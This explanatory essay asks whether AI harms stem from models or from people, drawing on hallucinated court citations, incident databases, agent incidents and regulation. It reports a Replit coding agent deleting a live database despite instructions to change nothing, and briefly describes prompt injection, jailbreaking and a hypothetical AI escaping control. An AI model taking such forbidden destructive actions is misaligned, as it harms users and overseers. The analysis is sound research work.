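Safeguards can also change after a release. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that Anthropic had cut the biology blocks on an earlier Fable by about 85% because they stopped too many harmless requests. The company still barred work with both peaceful and dangerous uses, such as virology and toxicology. A customer who assessed that product in July would have needed to reassess it in August, even if the model's weights had not changed.

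Comparing Fable and Mythos would not isolate the effect of their safeguards, because the models also differ in who may use them. If Mythos caused fewer incidents, the reason might be that Anthropic had chosen careful customers. The shared capabilities also still matter despite the safeguards, since someone who got around Fable's protections would have much the same abilities available as a Mythos user. The Code seems to account for this. Its references to a model's systemic risk cover versions with few or no safeguards, and evaluators are expected to have access to the version with the fewest.

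In some of Anthropic's tests, much also depended on the user. In one exercise, which Mowshowitz quotes from the system card, participants worked with Mythos 5.2 on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Yet the highest-rated report came from a team of phage experts, and no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The participants' own estimates are weaker evidence than a comparison with people who worked without the model. Still, the exercise suggests that a model's contribution is hard to separate from the knowledge of the person using it. Teams also had practical trouble that may have come from the product and tools around the model rather than from its abilities.

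### Invented citations in court

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, receives a case that doesn't exist, and cites it in a brief. Under the "but for" test, a common way to find a cause, a factor is a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The fake case would not have reached the judge if the chatbot hadn't invented it or if the lawyer had looked it up. Both the hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check therefore meet the test, so it can't be used to choose between them.

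Other factors may also count as causes. In the Delaware case, the only lawyer who escaped a fine was the local counsel. Law360 reports that he had received the brief at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors anyway. He might have found the false authorities if his colleagues had sent it a day earlier, so the late delivery could be a cause too, although no one would list it in a taxonomy of AI risks.

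Sometimes the test rejects factors that matter. According to Law360 Pulse's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*, a Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings. Removing any one of them would leave at least 45, so the court would very likely have punished the lawyer anyway. No single hallucination passes the test, although together they led to the punishment. The test gives a sensible answer here only if the hallucinations count as one factor.

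It can't divide the harm into shares either. Say a model invents 20 of every 100 citations it offers, and a lawyer fails to check one citation in ten. If errors and skipped checks are independent, the lawyer will file two false citations for every 100 the model offers:

0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02

When a lawyer files material that a model invented, the harm could have been prevented either by a model that never invented anything or by a lawyer who always checked. Removing either factor would prevent all of the harm, so this method assigns 100% to each factor and 200% in total. Attributing 60% of the harm to hallucination and 40% to carelessness would require a different method.

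Over-reliance makes it doubtful that model errors and missed checks are independent. If an improved model invents only 10 citations in 100, lawyers may trust it more and skip one check in five, which gives 0.10 × 0.20, or 0.02 again. These numbers are made up, and real lawyers may not relax that much. But the example shows how a better model could leave the number of false filings unchanged, which would be hard to explain by looking at the model or the lawyers separately.

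Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on AI-hallucinated material. In May 2025, Willison (2025) counted 116 cases from 12 countries in it. By late December, the total was about 712, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). On October 12, 2026, the software vendor Vaquill found 2,184 cases, roughly triple the December total, with 1,492 from the United States.

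This growth does not show whether models or lawyers have become less reliable, because nobody knows how many filings involve AI. The database contains only cases that a court noticed and wrote about, so it misses invented citations that nobody caught. Judges and opposing lawyers have probably also become better at looking for them.

The records also tend to identify the person more clearly than the model. In a British immigration case from November 2025, Charlotin lists one fabricated and four misrepresented precedents, and the outcome was a referral to the bar. In a Canadian case from the same month, a lawyer relied on a "British Columbia Fraudulent Transactions Act", and the tribunal declined to consider it because no such law exists. In both cases, Charlotin lists the AI tool only as "implied". If a court doesn't know which model a lawyer used, it can't tell whether that model was unusually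 unreliable. Some of the misrepresented precedents might even be human misreadings.

Courts have responded mainly by punishing the people who file the material, and fines are only part of it:

- A New York federal judge imposed sanctions that ended the case and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the false citations, as reported in Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.
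- In a Massachusetts insurance dispute, a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.
- New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer after ChatGPT invented police testimony in a murder appeal. The case appears in The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

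Some courts also try to prevent such filings. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) mentions an amended court rule that requires verification that a filing's authorities "exist and are accurately cited". Lawyers who use specialised software still need to check its output. The same article cites research by Magesh and colleagues (2025), who found that legal research systems that search a database before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, though newer versions may do better.

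The penalties are weak evidence of which cause mattered more. A judge has authority over the lawyer who signed a brief but usually not over the company that trained the model, and legal fault depends on duties as well as causes.

The apparent main cause also depends on what is being compared. If a hundred lawyers use the same chatbot, whether they check its citations will largely explain which of them end up in Charlotin's database. If one lawyer who never checks anything tries a hundred different chatbots, hallucination rates will explain most of the difference in how many invented citations that lawyer files. A professional body that disciplines lawyers will naturally make the first comparison and a law firm choosing software will make the second, so they can disagree about the main cause of invented citations while agreeing on all the facts.

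### Two arguments for a single origin

Some people would avoid the problem by assigning every risk to the same side. One argument makes all AI risks human-origin:

1. People's decisions produce every model and everything it does.
2. If people's decisions produce something, every risk from it originates with people.
3. Therefore, every AI risk is human-origin.

The first premise is true in a weak sense, since developers' choices shape every model. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge this even for AI systems that pursue their own goals, because people may introduce that behaviour during design and development. But people do not choose every result of their decisions. No developer chose, for example, the three wrong birthdays that a model gave for Kalai. The premise holds only if "produce" means that human decisions are among the causes of the model's behaviour.

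On that reading, the second premise makes the human-origin category too broad. Engineers make every important decision about a bridge, but a collapse caused by a cracked steel beam is obviously different from one caused by a driver who ignores the weight limit. Both collapses would count as "human-origin", so the label would not help an inspector tell them apart.

Some people might reasonably worry that talk of model failures lets developers avoid responsibility. The obvious remedy is to say who made the relevant decisions and whether they acted as developers, deployers or users. But this restores most of the distinction between model-origin and human-origin risks, with "the developer's choices" replacing "the model".

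The opposite argument makes every risk model-origin:

1. No harm from AI would have happened without a model.
2. If a harm could not have happened without something, that thing is its origin.
3. Therefore, every AI risk is model-origin.

Even the first premise, that these harms need a model, is doubtful. A developer can collect people's private data or strain a local power supply before training has produced a working model. Fraudsters also impersonated executives by telephone long before voice cloning, and a criminal without a voice generator might have succeeded with an imitation, in which case the victim would have lost the money anyway. Describing the harm as "fraud with a cloned voice" makes the premise true by definition, but leaves open whether the victim would have lost the money without the model.

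The second premise defines an origin as anything that passes the "but for" test. By that definition, the model is an origin of a cloned-voice fraud, but so are the fraudster, the bank's payment system and the victim's phone. The conclusion may then be true, but it no longer rules out a human origin, which is presumably what someone making this argument wants to do.

The argument is stronger when it concerns overall risk rather than individual harms. Suppose a city has 100 impersonation frauds a year, and cheap voice cloning raises the number to 150. Without the technology there would have been about 50 fewer frauds, but it may be impossible to say which 50, because some criminals who used a cloned voice would have managed without one. The Code similarly counts lower barriers for malicious actors as part of the risk. A model can thus add to a risk, alongside the criminals who use it, even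 if nobody can prove that it was necessary for any particular crime.

### Three ways to label a shared cause

When a model and a person both contribute to a harm, a taxonomy can label the nearest cause, label every contributing cause, or add a category for interactions between them.

The nearest cause of a harm is the last thing to go wrong before it. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a study of reported incidents, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) ask, as one of their guiding questions, whether this cause was primarily human or technical. For an invented citation, it would be human, because the lawyer failed to check. This method gives each case one label, which makes cases easy to count.

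Labelling a harm by its nearest cause favours human labels, because a person often takes the last step. The label can change while the model stays the same. If a hiring manager posts an advert with an invented qualification, the nearest cause is the manager's failure to read it. If the company lets an agent post the advert directly, the nearest cause is the hallucination. The company could therefore reduce its recorded human-origin incidents by removing the people who check the model's output. In prompt injection, the nearest cause is unclear, because the attacker acted first, but the user's request set off the attack and the model then followed the hidden instruction.

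Labelling all contributing causes avoids this. Li and colleagues also do this in part by recording every failure mode that applies to an incident, so a single case can include both hallucination and malicious use. Gipiškis and colleagues likewise accept that a risk source may belong to several categories, and they leave readers to choose a taxonomy that suits them. The Code goes further for the most serious incidents. Under the Code, developers should report the chain of events, the model's outputs, the inputs behind them and any safeguards that failed.

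This method has two problems. A list of causes has no natural end, so a thorough investigation will make an incident look more complicated than a hasty one will. Giving an incident several labels also breaks the rule that it should have only one characteristic per dimension. The second problem is easier to solve. A taxonomy could replace the single "origin" dimension with several yes-or-no questions. Did the model produce false or unwanted output? Did someone skip a check? Did anyone intend harm? Did the system have more access than its task required? An incident with several causes would then still have only one answer to each question.

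The "but for" test could help limit the list of factors, even though it doesn't identify a single cause. A factor would count if the harm probably wouldn't have happened without it and someone could reasonably have changed it. Similar faults, such as the 46 hallucinations in Florida, would count together. Investigators would still disagree about borderline factors, especially about what someone could reasonably have changed.

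A category for interactions has a basis in safety engineering. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the older practice of examining each component separately and adding up the results does not work for systems in which people and software interact freely. They evaluate AI in three layers: the system's capabilities, its interaction with people, and its wider effects on society. Over-reliance fits naturally in the second layer, while most frameworks have to put it in a category that suits it less well.

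The three layers describe what an evaluator examines, rather than what causes a harm, and Weidinger and colleagues say that the boundaries between them are gradual. For example, adversarial testing measures what a model can do, but it can also measure how hard it would be for a malicious user to make the model misbehave. If a taxonomy treated the second layer as an origin of risk, that category could include nearly every chatbot harm, because almost all of them involve someone who reads the output. The label would then probably give a company no new information, since it would only show that a person and a model were both involved.

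The category would be more useful if it covered only harms in which the model or the person changes how the other behaves. Over-reliance fits this definition because polished output makes the reader less likely to check it. Voice-cloning fraud has two causes, the fraudster and the model, but it doesn't fit if the fraudster already wanted the money and the model only supplied the means. It would fit if the ease of cloning tempted the fraudster to commit the fraud.

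Recording each contributing cause as a separate answer therefore seems the best of the three methods, with an added entry for interaction in this narrow sense. Someone who needs a quick count could still mark the nearest cause. An invented citation would get a "yes" for both false output and a skipped check. The interaction entry would depend on why the lawyer trusted the chatbot. It might often stay blank, because a judge can punish a false citation without finding that out.

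## What records of real incidents show

Recording every cause that contributed to an AI harm requires knowing what happened, and most of that information comes from public databases whose editors collect news reports of harmful events. Two widely used ones are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University used both to study how harms from generative AI arise.

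### 499 generative AI incidents

Li and colleagues went through the two databases by hand and kept the 499 incidents in which a generative AI system was at fault. They did not use the OECD's incident monitor, because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader. Two researchers trained on a random tenth of the cases, coded the rest independently and met regularly to settle every disagreement. For each incident, they recorded up to two harms, up to two harmed groups and every failure mode that applied. They identified 14 failure modes and grouped them by the stage at which each arises.

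| Stage | Incidents | Most common failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198); undisclosed or unwelcome use (80); improper use (23) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56); failure to comply with contextual norms (36); weakness against adversarial prompts (19) |
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86); poor-quality training data (25) |
| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6); lack of transparency about the model's limits (3) |

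"Undisclosed or unwelcome use" means using AI where others expected human work, such as when a student hands in an AI-generated essay. "Improper use" means relying on AI for a task that requires professional training or has industry standards, without properly checking the output.

The counts for the stages add up to 540, more than the 499 incidents, because one incident can involve failures at several stages. Li and Bickersteth, in *Existing Risks of Generative AI*, give the example of a Colorado lawyer who filed invented citations, which they code as both hallucination and improper use. The counts for individual failure modes add up to 557, because an incident can also have two failure modes from the same stage. That is still only about 1.1 per incident, and if every incident has at least one, no more than 58 can have more than one.

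Most of the incidents harmed people or organisations that had not used the system. The largest category, harms to autonomy (178), consists mainly of impersonation and violations of people's rights to their work or likeness. All but one of these cases harmed an outsider. Harms to outsiders most often came from use-related failures, especially malicious use and undisclosed use. Among people who did interact with the system, hallucination was the most common failure mode. Li and colleagues infer that testing a model's capabilities mostly helps protect its users, and that protecting everyone else also requires studying how people use it.

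The results also depend on what the systems produce. Malicious use was the most common failure mode for systems that generate images, audio or video, while hallucination was common among those that generate text. A database with more chatbot incidents and fewer deepfakes would probably have a smaller share of incidents with human causes.

### How the counting rule changes the human share

People's use of AI contributed to 301 of the 499 incidents, or 60%, but the share with a human origin depends heavily on what counts as human. Li and colleagues' published totals are enough to calculate the share under other rules. Two of the rules give a range because the totals do not show exactly which failure modes occurred together.

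| An incident counts as human-origin if... | Incidents | Share of 499 |
|---|---|---|
| someone used AI maliciously | 198 | 40% |
| all its failures are use-related | 260 to 301 | 52% to 60% |
| at least one failure is use-related | 301 | 60% |
| at least one failure is use-related or concerns a developer's data collection | 346 to 387 | 69% to 78% |

The second row follows from the stage totals. The 198 incidents without a use-related failure must each have at least one of the 239 labels from the other three stages. That leaves at most 41 of those labels for incidents with a use-related failure, so at least 260 incidents had only use-related failures.

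The last row adds cases in which developers gathered data without people's informed consent. Li and colleagues class this as a design failure, but it is also a human decision. With the same labels, the human share therefore ranges from 40% to 78%, depending on which cases are counted as human.

Missing safeguards make the share even less certain. The list of failure modes includes "failure of safety guardrails", which the coders used 13 times for a safety feature that failed or caused a new problem, but it has no entry for missing safety features. In one example from Li and Bickersteth, two men in China used deepfake videos to get past a tax authority's facial recognition and issue fake invoices. The only failure mode listed for this incident is malicious use, although the authority's check also failed.

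If each of the 198 malicious uses also counted as a missing safeguard, the share of incidents with a failure outside the use stage would rise from at most 48% to at least 79%. This assumption is extreme because no developer could block every misuse. A request for a fraudulent email can look just like a request for an honest one. But some tools for making fake nude images lack even a mention of consent, and it seems odd to record only the user's failure in those cases.

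The coders' instructions may also have favoured human causes. Coders could record any number of failure modes, but the coding scheme described a failure mode as the issue that "most proximally contributed to the harm". Like the question about the nearest cause, this wording draws attention to the user. It may also explain why so few incidents have more than one failure mode.

Li and colleagues state that their results show associations and generally cannot establish what caused a harm. However, in the abstract for *From Existential to Existing Risks of Generative AI*, a conference talk on the same data, Li and Bickersteth (2025) wrote that most reported incidents "are caused by use-related issues".

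### Which incidents become public

Li and colleagues expect their data to overrepresent sensational harms and underrepresent problems in design and development. Journalists are more likely to write about a deepfake of a politician than about badly cleaned training data, and companies have little reason to publish faults they find during testing. This would inflate the share of incidents attributed to humans, although missing cases of employees secretly misusing AI at work would have the opposite effect.

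Companies rarely report their own incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the financial filings of the companies involved, all registered with the US securities regulator. The companies themselves had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), a study of 202 privacy and ethical incidents, also found little reporting by developers and users.

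Both databases mostly omit slow harms because they define an incident as a single event. If office workers gradually lose the ability to write without a chatbot, the harm doesn't happen on any particular day. Li and colleagues think such harms, which include psychological addiction and isolation, may fall largely on users. Including them could weaken the finding that outsiders suffer most.

The human share also depends on what a database's founders decided to collect. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026) recalls that "accidents, failures, malfunctions" was unsuitable as a name for the AIID's entries in 2018 because it would not cover intended harms. A database of malfunctions would have left out most of the frauds and fake nudes that now make up much of the record.

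Security databases, by contrast, mainly record technical exploits, such as prompt injection and data leaks. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) combines 6,297 incidents from software security advisories with 342 from the AIAAIC, whose entries describe discrimination and deepfakes. About 95% of the collection consists of technical weaknesses because most of the records come from the advisories.

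Even within one collection, the choice of cases can change whether misuse or system failure appears more common. Allmendinger and colleagues gathered 9,001 incidents from the AIID, the AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, covering January 2016 to September 2026. Malicious actors and misuse accounted for 43% of them, and failures and limitations of AI systems for 13%. Among the 1,901 incidents that the researchers could compare with company filings, misuse fell to 8% and system failures rose to 30%. The main reason is that 1,706 of the 3,828 misuse incidents had no named provider or deployer.

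### Other coded collections

Velázquez and colleagues (2024) analysed 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds and came to nearly the opposite conclusions. Li and colleagues report that most of the harms in that study were not malicious and that the vast majority affected the person interacting with the system. They attribute the contrast to differences between generative and older AI. For instance, a driver-assistance system that brakes too late can injure the driver, while a deepfake usually hurts someone who never used the software. A 2024 study of speech generators by Hutiri and colleagues supports this explanation, since most of the harms it covers also fell on people who weren't using the system.

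The explanation is plausible, but the methods differed too. Velázquez and colleagues had language models classify the incidents, while the Carnegie Mellon researchers did it themselves. Some of the gap may come from how each group defined harm and malice.

MIT's AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify every incident in the AIID by actor, intent and timing, using the AI Risk Repository's labels. About half of the incidents are intentional, and 2% occurred before deployment. MIT reports that the shares of intentional and human-caused incidents rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share attributed to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Over the same period, incidents involving image, voice and video generators grew to about half of the total.

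Model failures can increase even as their share of incidents falls. If a database had 60 model failures among 100 incidents in one year and 90 among 300 in the next, their share would fall from 60% to 30% while their number rose by half. The total number of incidents is growing. The AIID's count for the first ten months of 2025 had already passed the total for 2024, according to Booth (2026).

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assigned a single primary failure mode to each of 1,331 incidents involving children. They attributed 59% to human, organisational and contextual failures in deployment, 22% to misuse, 15% to the model's behaviour and 4% to the handling of private data. They conclude that harm to children mostly occurs alongside failures outside the model, which benchmarks cannot detect.

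That conclusion rests partly on one large category, "violation of contextual norms". It covers 398 incidents in which a system broke expectations about matters such as safety or suitability for a child's age. In one, Snap's chatbot discussed inappropriate topics with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. Jiao and colleagues class this as a deployment failure because Snap put the chatbot into an app with many young users, but the model arguably should have responded differently to a child. The Carnegie Mellon researchers put their own category for breaches of contextual norms, which they define somewhat differently, under development and evaluation. If all 398 incidents moved to model behaviour, its share would rise from 15% to 45%.

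### Incidents involving AI agents

The growth of deepfakes has increased the share of recorded incidents that originate with humans, but agents may increase the share that originate with models. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, collected 253 agent incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 that caused real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In those 62, the agent did what its task required but missed an ordinary hazard.

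News reports of such incidents can blame the wrong party. One headline said an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster's own investigation blamed human error. Wang and colleagues checked each of the 253 records against the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76, although most of the mistakes were in details such as dates or model names.

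They also tested causes by experiment, which the other studies of incident reports did not do. They rebuilt 96 incidents offline, each with a control version that lacked only the cause named in the report. In one incident, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database in July 2025 despite instructions to change nothing. The cause named in the report was that the agent's development work used the same database as the live website. In the rebuilt version, current models wiped the live data in about half of the sessions. When the tests used a temporary database instead, the data survived all 15 sessions.

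Across all the rebuilt incidents, agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18% to 33% of sessions, compared with at most 1% without the hazard. This comparison is an experimental "but for" test, and the hazard clearly passes it. In the Replit case, the hazard was a shared database that people had set up. But the model's behaviour also mattered, because the models avoided the mistake in most sessions and some avoided it more often than others. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence reduced the harm for all five models. The experiments therefore support attributing such incidents to both the agent and its surroundings.

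Wang and colleagues found no attacker in 62 of 72 cases, but this does not by itself show that agents have changed the overall mix of intentional and unintentional harm. They counted only events in which an agent acted through a tool, which excludes ordinary deepfakes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) covers 695 incidents, but includes only harms that arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. It can therefore show which kinds of interaction go wrong, but not how common they are compared with other causes. If agent incidents become a larger part of the general databases, the share of intentional harm in them will probably fall.

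Agent incidents may also need a different kind of record. When a report named several causes, Wang and colleagues kept the one closest to the agent's decision. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) instead proposes tracing a chain of causes, including training and design choices and external conditions. Establishing how a prompt injection succeeded, for example, would require information that developers hold and news reports rarely contain.

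### How well coders agree

To measure how far two coders agree, researchers often use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two coders agree on 80% of cases and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.6. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a similar measure. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

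On a sample of 150 incidents, Jiao and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.73 for the type of harm but only 0.67 for the failure mode, so they treat all their findings about failure modes as provisional. Some of the worst disagreements were over whether a use was improper or malicious, which is part of the distinction between human error and human intent. The Carnegie Mellon researchers resolved their disagreements by discussion but did not report how often they had disagreed.

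Language models tend to agree more. Allmendinger and colleagues used one model as their main coder. On 100 incidents, it agreed with a human coder with a kappa of 0.92 across the labels. When a second model coded a sample, the two models agreed less on who had deployed a system (0.66 to 0.84) than on who had provided it (0.86 to 0.92). In the agent study, two models from different companies reached 0.65 to 0.88, depending on the label. High agreement between models can mislead, because they may make the same mistakes. Neither people nor models can recover a cause that the original report got wrong.

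MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) compares eight language models with two human experts who independently labelled ten incidents. The experts' agreement on the severity of harm was only 0.31. On causes, every model matched the experts' final agreed labels more often than the experts had initially matched each other.

A model can match the eventual label more often than two experts match each other without being more accurate than either expert. Suppose each expert chose the eventual label 80% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated. On a question with two possible answers, they would match each other 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while an equally accurate model would match the eventual label 80% of the time. MIT calls the study a pilot and plans a larger one.

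### Incidents and listed risks

The AI Risk Repository attributes slightly more of its listed risks to AI than to humans. Only 35% of the listed risks are intentional, compared with about half of the incidents in the tracker. These results are compatible because the repository lists risks that researchers thought worth warning about, while the tracker records incidents that happened and became public.

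Suppose a taxonomy has two entries, one for voice-cloning fraud and one for an AI system that escapes human control. Half of its risks come from people and half from AI. If the fraud happens 200 times and no system escapes, every incident in the database has a human cause. The database would be a poor reason to stop preparing for an escape, because the absence of a rare disaster over a few years is weak evidence about its probability. The taxonomy's even split would also be a poor reason for a fraud department to spend half its budget on preparing for an escape.

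Neither percentage measures risk in the sense of probability combined with severity. A fake celebrity advert and a fatal accident each count as one incident, so among a thousand such adverts the accident would barely change the percentages. To estimate probability, researchers would need to know how often people used the same systems without harm. A chatbot with 50 reported failures in a million conversations is more reliable than one with 10 in a thousand, but an incident database would list five times as many failures for the first.

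## Choosing controls by origin

A company that wants to reduce AI harms has to decide which controls to pay for, and incident counts are little help. Many frameworks suggest a shortcut, which is to deal with each risk where it starts. Van der Meulen and colleagues advise managers to handle embedded risks through their vendors and enacted risks through their own governance, and Google DeepMind's researchers grouped their risks by the defence each one needs. If the shortcut works, a company that has sorted its risks by origin has already done much of the work of managing them.

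### The usual pairing

| Control | Usual target | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the training data or rewards | Model-origin risk | The developer, or a deployer that trains the model further |
| Testing the model | Model-origin risk | The developer, the deployer or an outside evaluator |
| Contract terms, such as notice of updates | Model-origin risk | The deployer, if the vendor agrees |
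| Access rules | Human-origin risk | The deployer for its staff, the developer for its customers |
| Staff training | Human-origin risk | The deployer |
| Review of outputs | Human-origin risk | The user or a colleague |
| Monitoring | Human-origin risk | Whoever holds the logs |

Not everyone can use every control. A small firm can test a licensed model's answers but probably can't retrain the model or negotiate the contract. An employer can't monitor the prompts that staff enter through personal chatbot accounts. Someone who asks a public chatbot for advice at home has no employer to write rules or check the answer, so they have to rely on the developer's safeguards and their own judgment.

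### From cause to remedy

Most harms from generative AI have several causes, and the easiest one to prevent may have little to do with whether the risk is labeled model-origin or human-origin. The reasoning for pairing controls with origins is that a control works by removing the cause of a harm, so knowing the cause is enough to choose the control. This would be right if each harm had one cause.

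A fraudster asking a chatbot for a phishing email is a human-origin risk, but most of the human-side controls in the table barely affect it, because the fraudster won't attend staff training or submit the email for review. The developer, however, can train the model to refuse such requests or use a second model to screen them. Conversely, hallucination comes from the model, but a law firm usually can't retrain the model it licenses, while a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes.

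Car manufacturers must similarly design for failures that drivers cause through "ordinary abuse" of a vehicle, even if the law or a contract prohibits that abuse, according to an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute.

Some taxonomies already treat cause and remedy as separate questions. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) sorts IBM's list of risks by origin into input, inference, output and non-technical risks. The software that accompanies the list links risks to controls separately. Some controls are detectors, programs that run alongside a model and flag problems such as social bias or prompt injection. Others are recommended actions that the researchers took from NIST's framework.

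Origin can still narrow the choice of controls. Suppose an AI assistant uses slightly more masculine wording in adverts for senior jobs. Each advert looks acceptable, so a manager who reads one draft at a time would not notice the pattern, but a test on a thousand drafts would reveal it. Correcting the model would also help all its users at once, whereas a human check has to succeed every time.

### Governing models or governing uses

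Lawmakers face the same choice on a larger scale. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) describes a key debate over whether regulation should focus on AI models or on their uses.

The best argument for governing models is that some problems can be fixed only by the companies that develop them. Ritchie's newsletter post *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* gives the example of resistance to jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. The companies that build the most advanced models have the expertise and means to improve this resistance. A hospital, a bank and a school that license the same model do not, so a separate rule for each would be confusing and achieve little. Rules on use also have little effect on criminals, who will ignore them. The developer's decision to release a model may be the last point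 at which a law-abiding party has control over a dangerous capability.

The best argument for governing uses is that the same output can be harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, and the developer often can't tell which setting applies. A rough estimate of a drug dose may do no harm in a novel but kill a patient if used on a hospital ward. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* makes the related argument that the origin of the training data and its fit with the intended application indicate a system's suitability more reliably than its size or computing power. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay reports critics' further objection that model rules can block useful applications while preventing little harm. A malicious user can often get around a technical safeguard or switch to a model without one. Ordinary users also use models in ways developers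 did not plan for, such as holding very long conversations, which can make a model's safety training less effective.

The essay finds many of these criticisms compelling, but it mainly objects to fixing components one at a time. After Hurricane Katrina, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system because a levee had broken. Weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths, and a better levee does not fix those problems. The essay therefore recommends starting from the harm and mapping the people, organisations and software that together produce it before deciding where to act.

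Rules for models also need a threshold. According to the Center for Data Innovation, California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and applies its strictest rules to developers with at least $500 million in revenue. The center says three US states and the European Union have statutes on the most capable general-purpose models, and warns that a threshold can burden harmless models or miss risky ones. The scope of rules for uses is also hard to define, because nobody can list everything people will do with a general-purpose assistant.

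Some proposals avoid choosing between the two. Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as organisations. *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026) sets out Google's preference for safety standards and voluntary audits for frontier models, and for adapting existing laws to cover common applications. Google sells both frontier models and applications, so it has an interest in keeping the audits voluntary, but the division is sensible. The case for acting on the model is strong when it could help someone make a biological weapon, because one success might be catastrophic and the user would not cooperate. When a chatbot misstates a refund policy, the harm depends on how much money is involved and whether anyone checks, which the deployer knows best.

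### A worked example

Even when a company could act on either the model or its use, it still has to decide how much to spend on each. The following example is invented. An assistant drafts 10,000 answers to customers each month, and 2% of them are wrong. Reviewers read every draft but miss 25% of the errors, and each missed error costs the company $400. The expected monthly loss is:

10,000 × 0.02 × 0.25 × $400 = $20,000

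| Situation | Wrong drafts | Errors missed | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 200 | 50 | $20,000 |
| The model makes half as many errors | 100 | 25 | $10,000 |
| Reviewers miss only 10% of errors | 200 | 20 | $8,000 |
| Both improvements | 100 | 10 | $4,000 |
| The model makes half as many errors, but reviewers miss 50% | 100 | 50 | $20,000 |

Every wrong draft starts with the model, so a company that chose controls by origin would buy the better model. That would save $10,000 a month, while better review would save $12,000.

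The choice also depends on cost. Saving $12,000 on 10,000 answers is $1.20 per answer, which pays for two extra minutes of review on each if reviewers cost $36 an hour. If cutting missed errors to 10% took three extra minutes per answer, the company would spend $18,000 to save $12,000, and it might be more economical to buy the better model.

The value of each control also depends on the other. Once the company has the better model, cutting missed errors from 25% to 10% saves only $6,000, because there are fewer errors to catch, and the company can afford only one extra minute per draft. If two departments each calculated their savings from the starting point, their estimates would total $22,000 a month, more than the entire loss.

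In the last row, reviewers become careless because the model is better, and this cancels the gain. If the new model costs more, the company is worse off. The same thing happened to the lawyers in the earlier example, who checked fewer citations after their chatbot improved. Answering more customers can also cancel the gain. If the company used the better model to answer 30,000 customers and reviewers still missed 25% of errors, the loss would be $30,000, even though each answer would be safer.

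### Why reviewers may miss more

Some experimental evidence suggests that better AI can make people less careful. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the trade-off between an AI's accuracy and the effort of the people working with it, and reports an experiment in which recruiters assessed résumés. According to Collins's summary in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé and followed its recommendations blindly, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and improved over time.

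Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyse the problem mathematically. As in the worked example, an error gets through only if the AI makes it and the reviewer misses it. If p is the AI's error rate and q(e) is the chance that a reviewer who makes effort e will catch an error, then:

accuracy of the final answers = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the company pays reviewers R for each correct answer. When the AI's error rate p is small, nearly every answer is already correct, so careful reading rarely increases a reviewer's pay. In a simple version where q(e) = e and effort costs the reviewer e²/2, the reviewer's best choice is e = pR. If p falls from 2% to 1%, the company must double R to keep reviewers equally careful. Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment scheme based only on the accuracy of the answers, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort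 grows without limit as p approaches zero.

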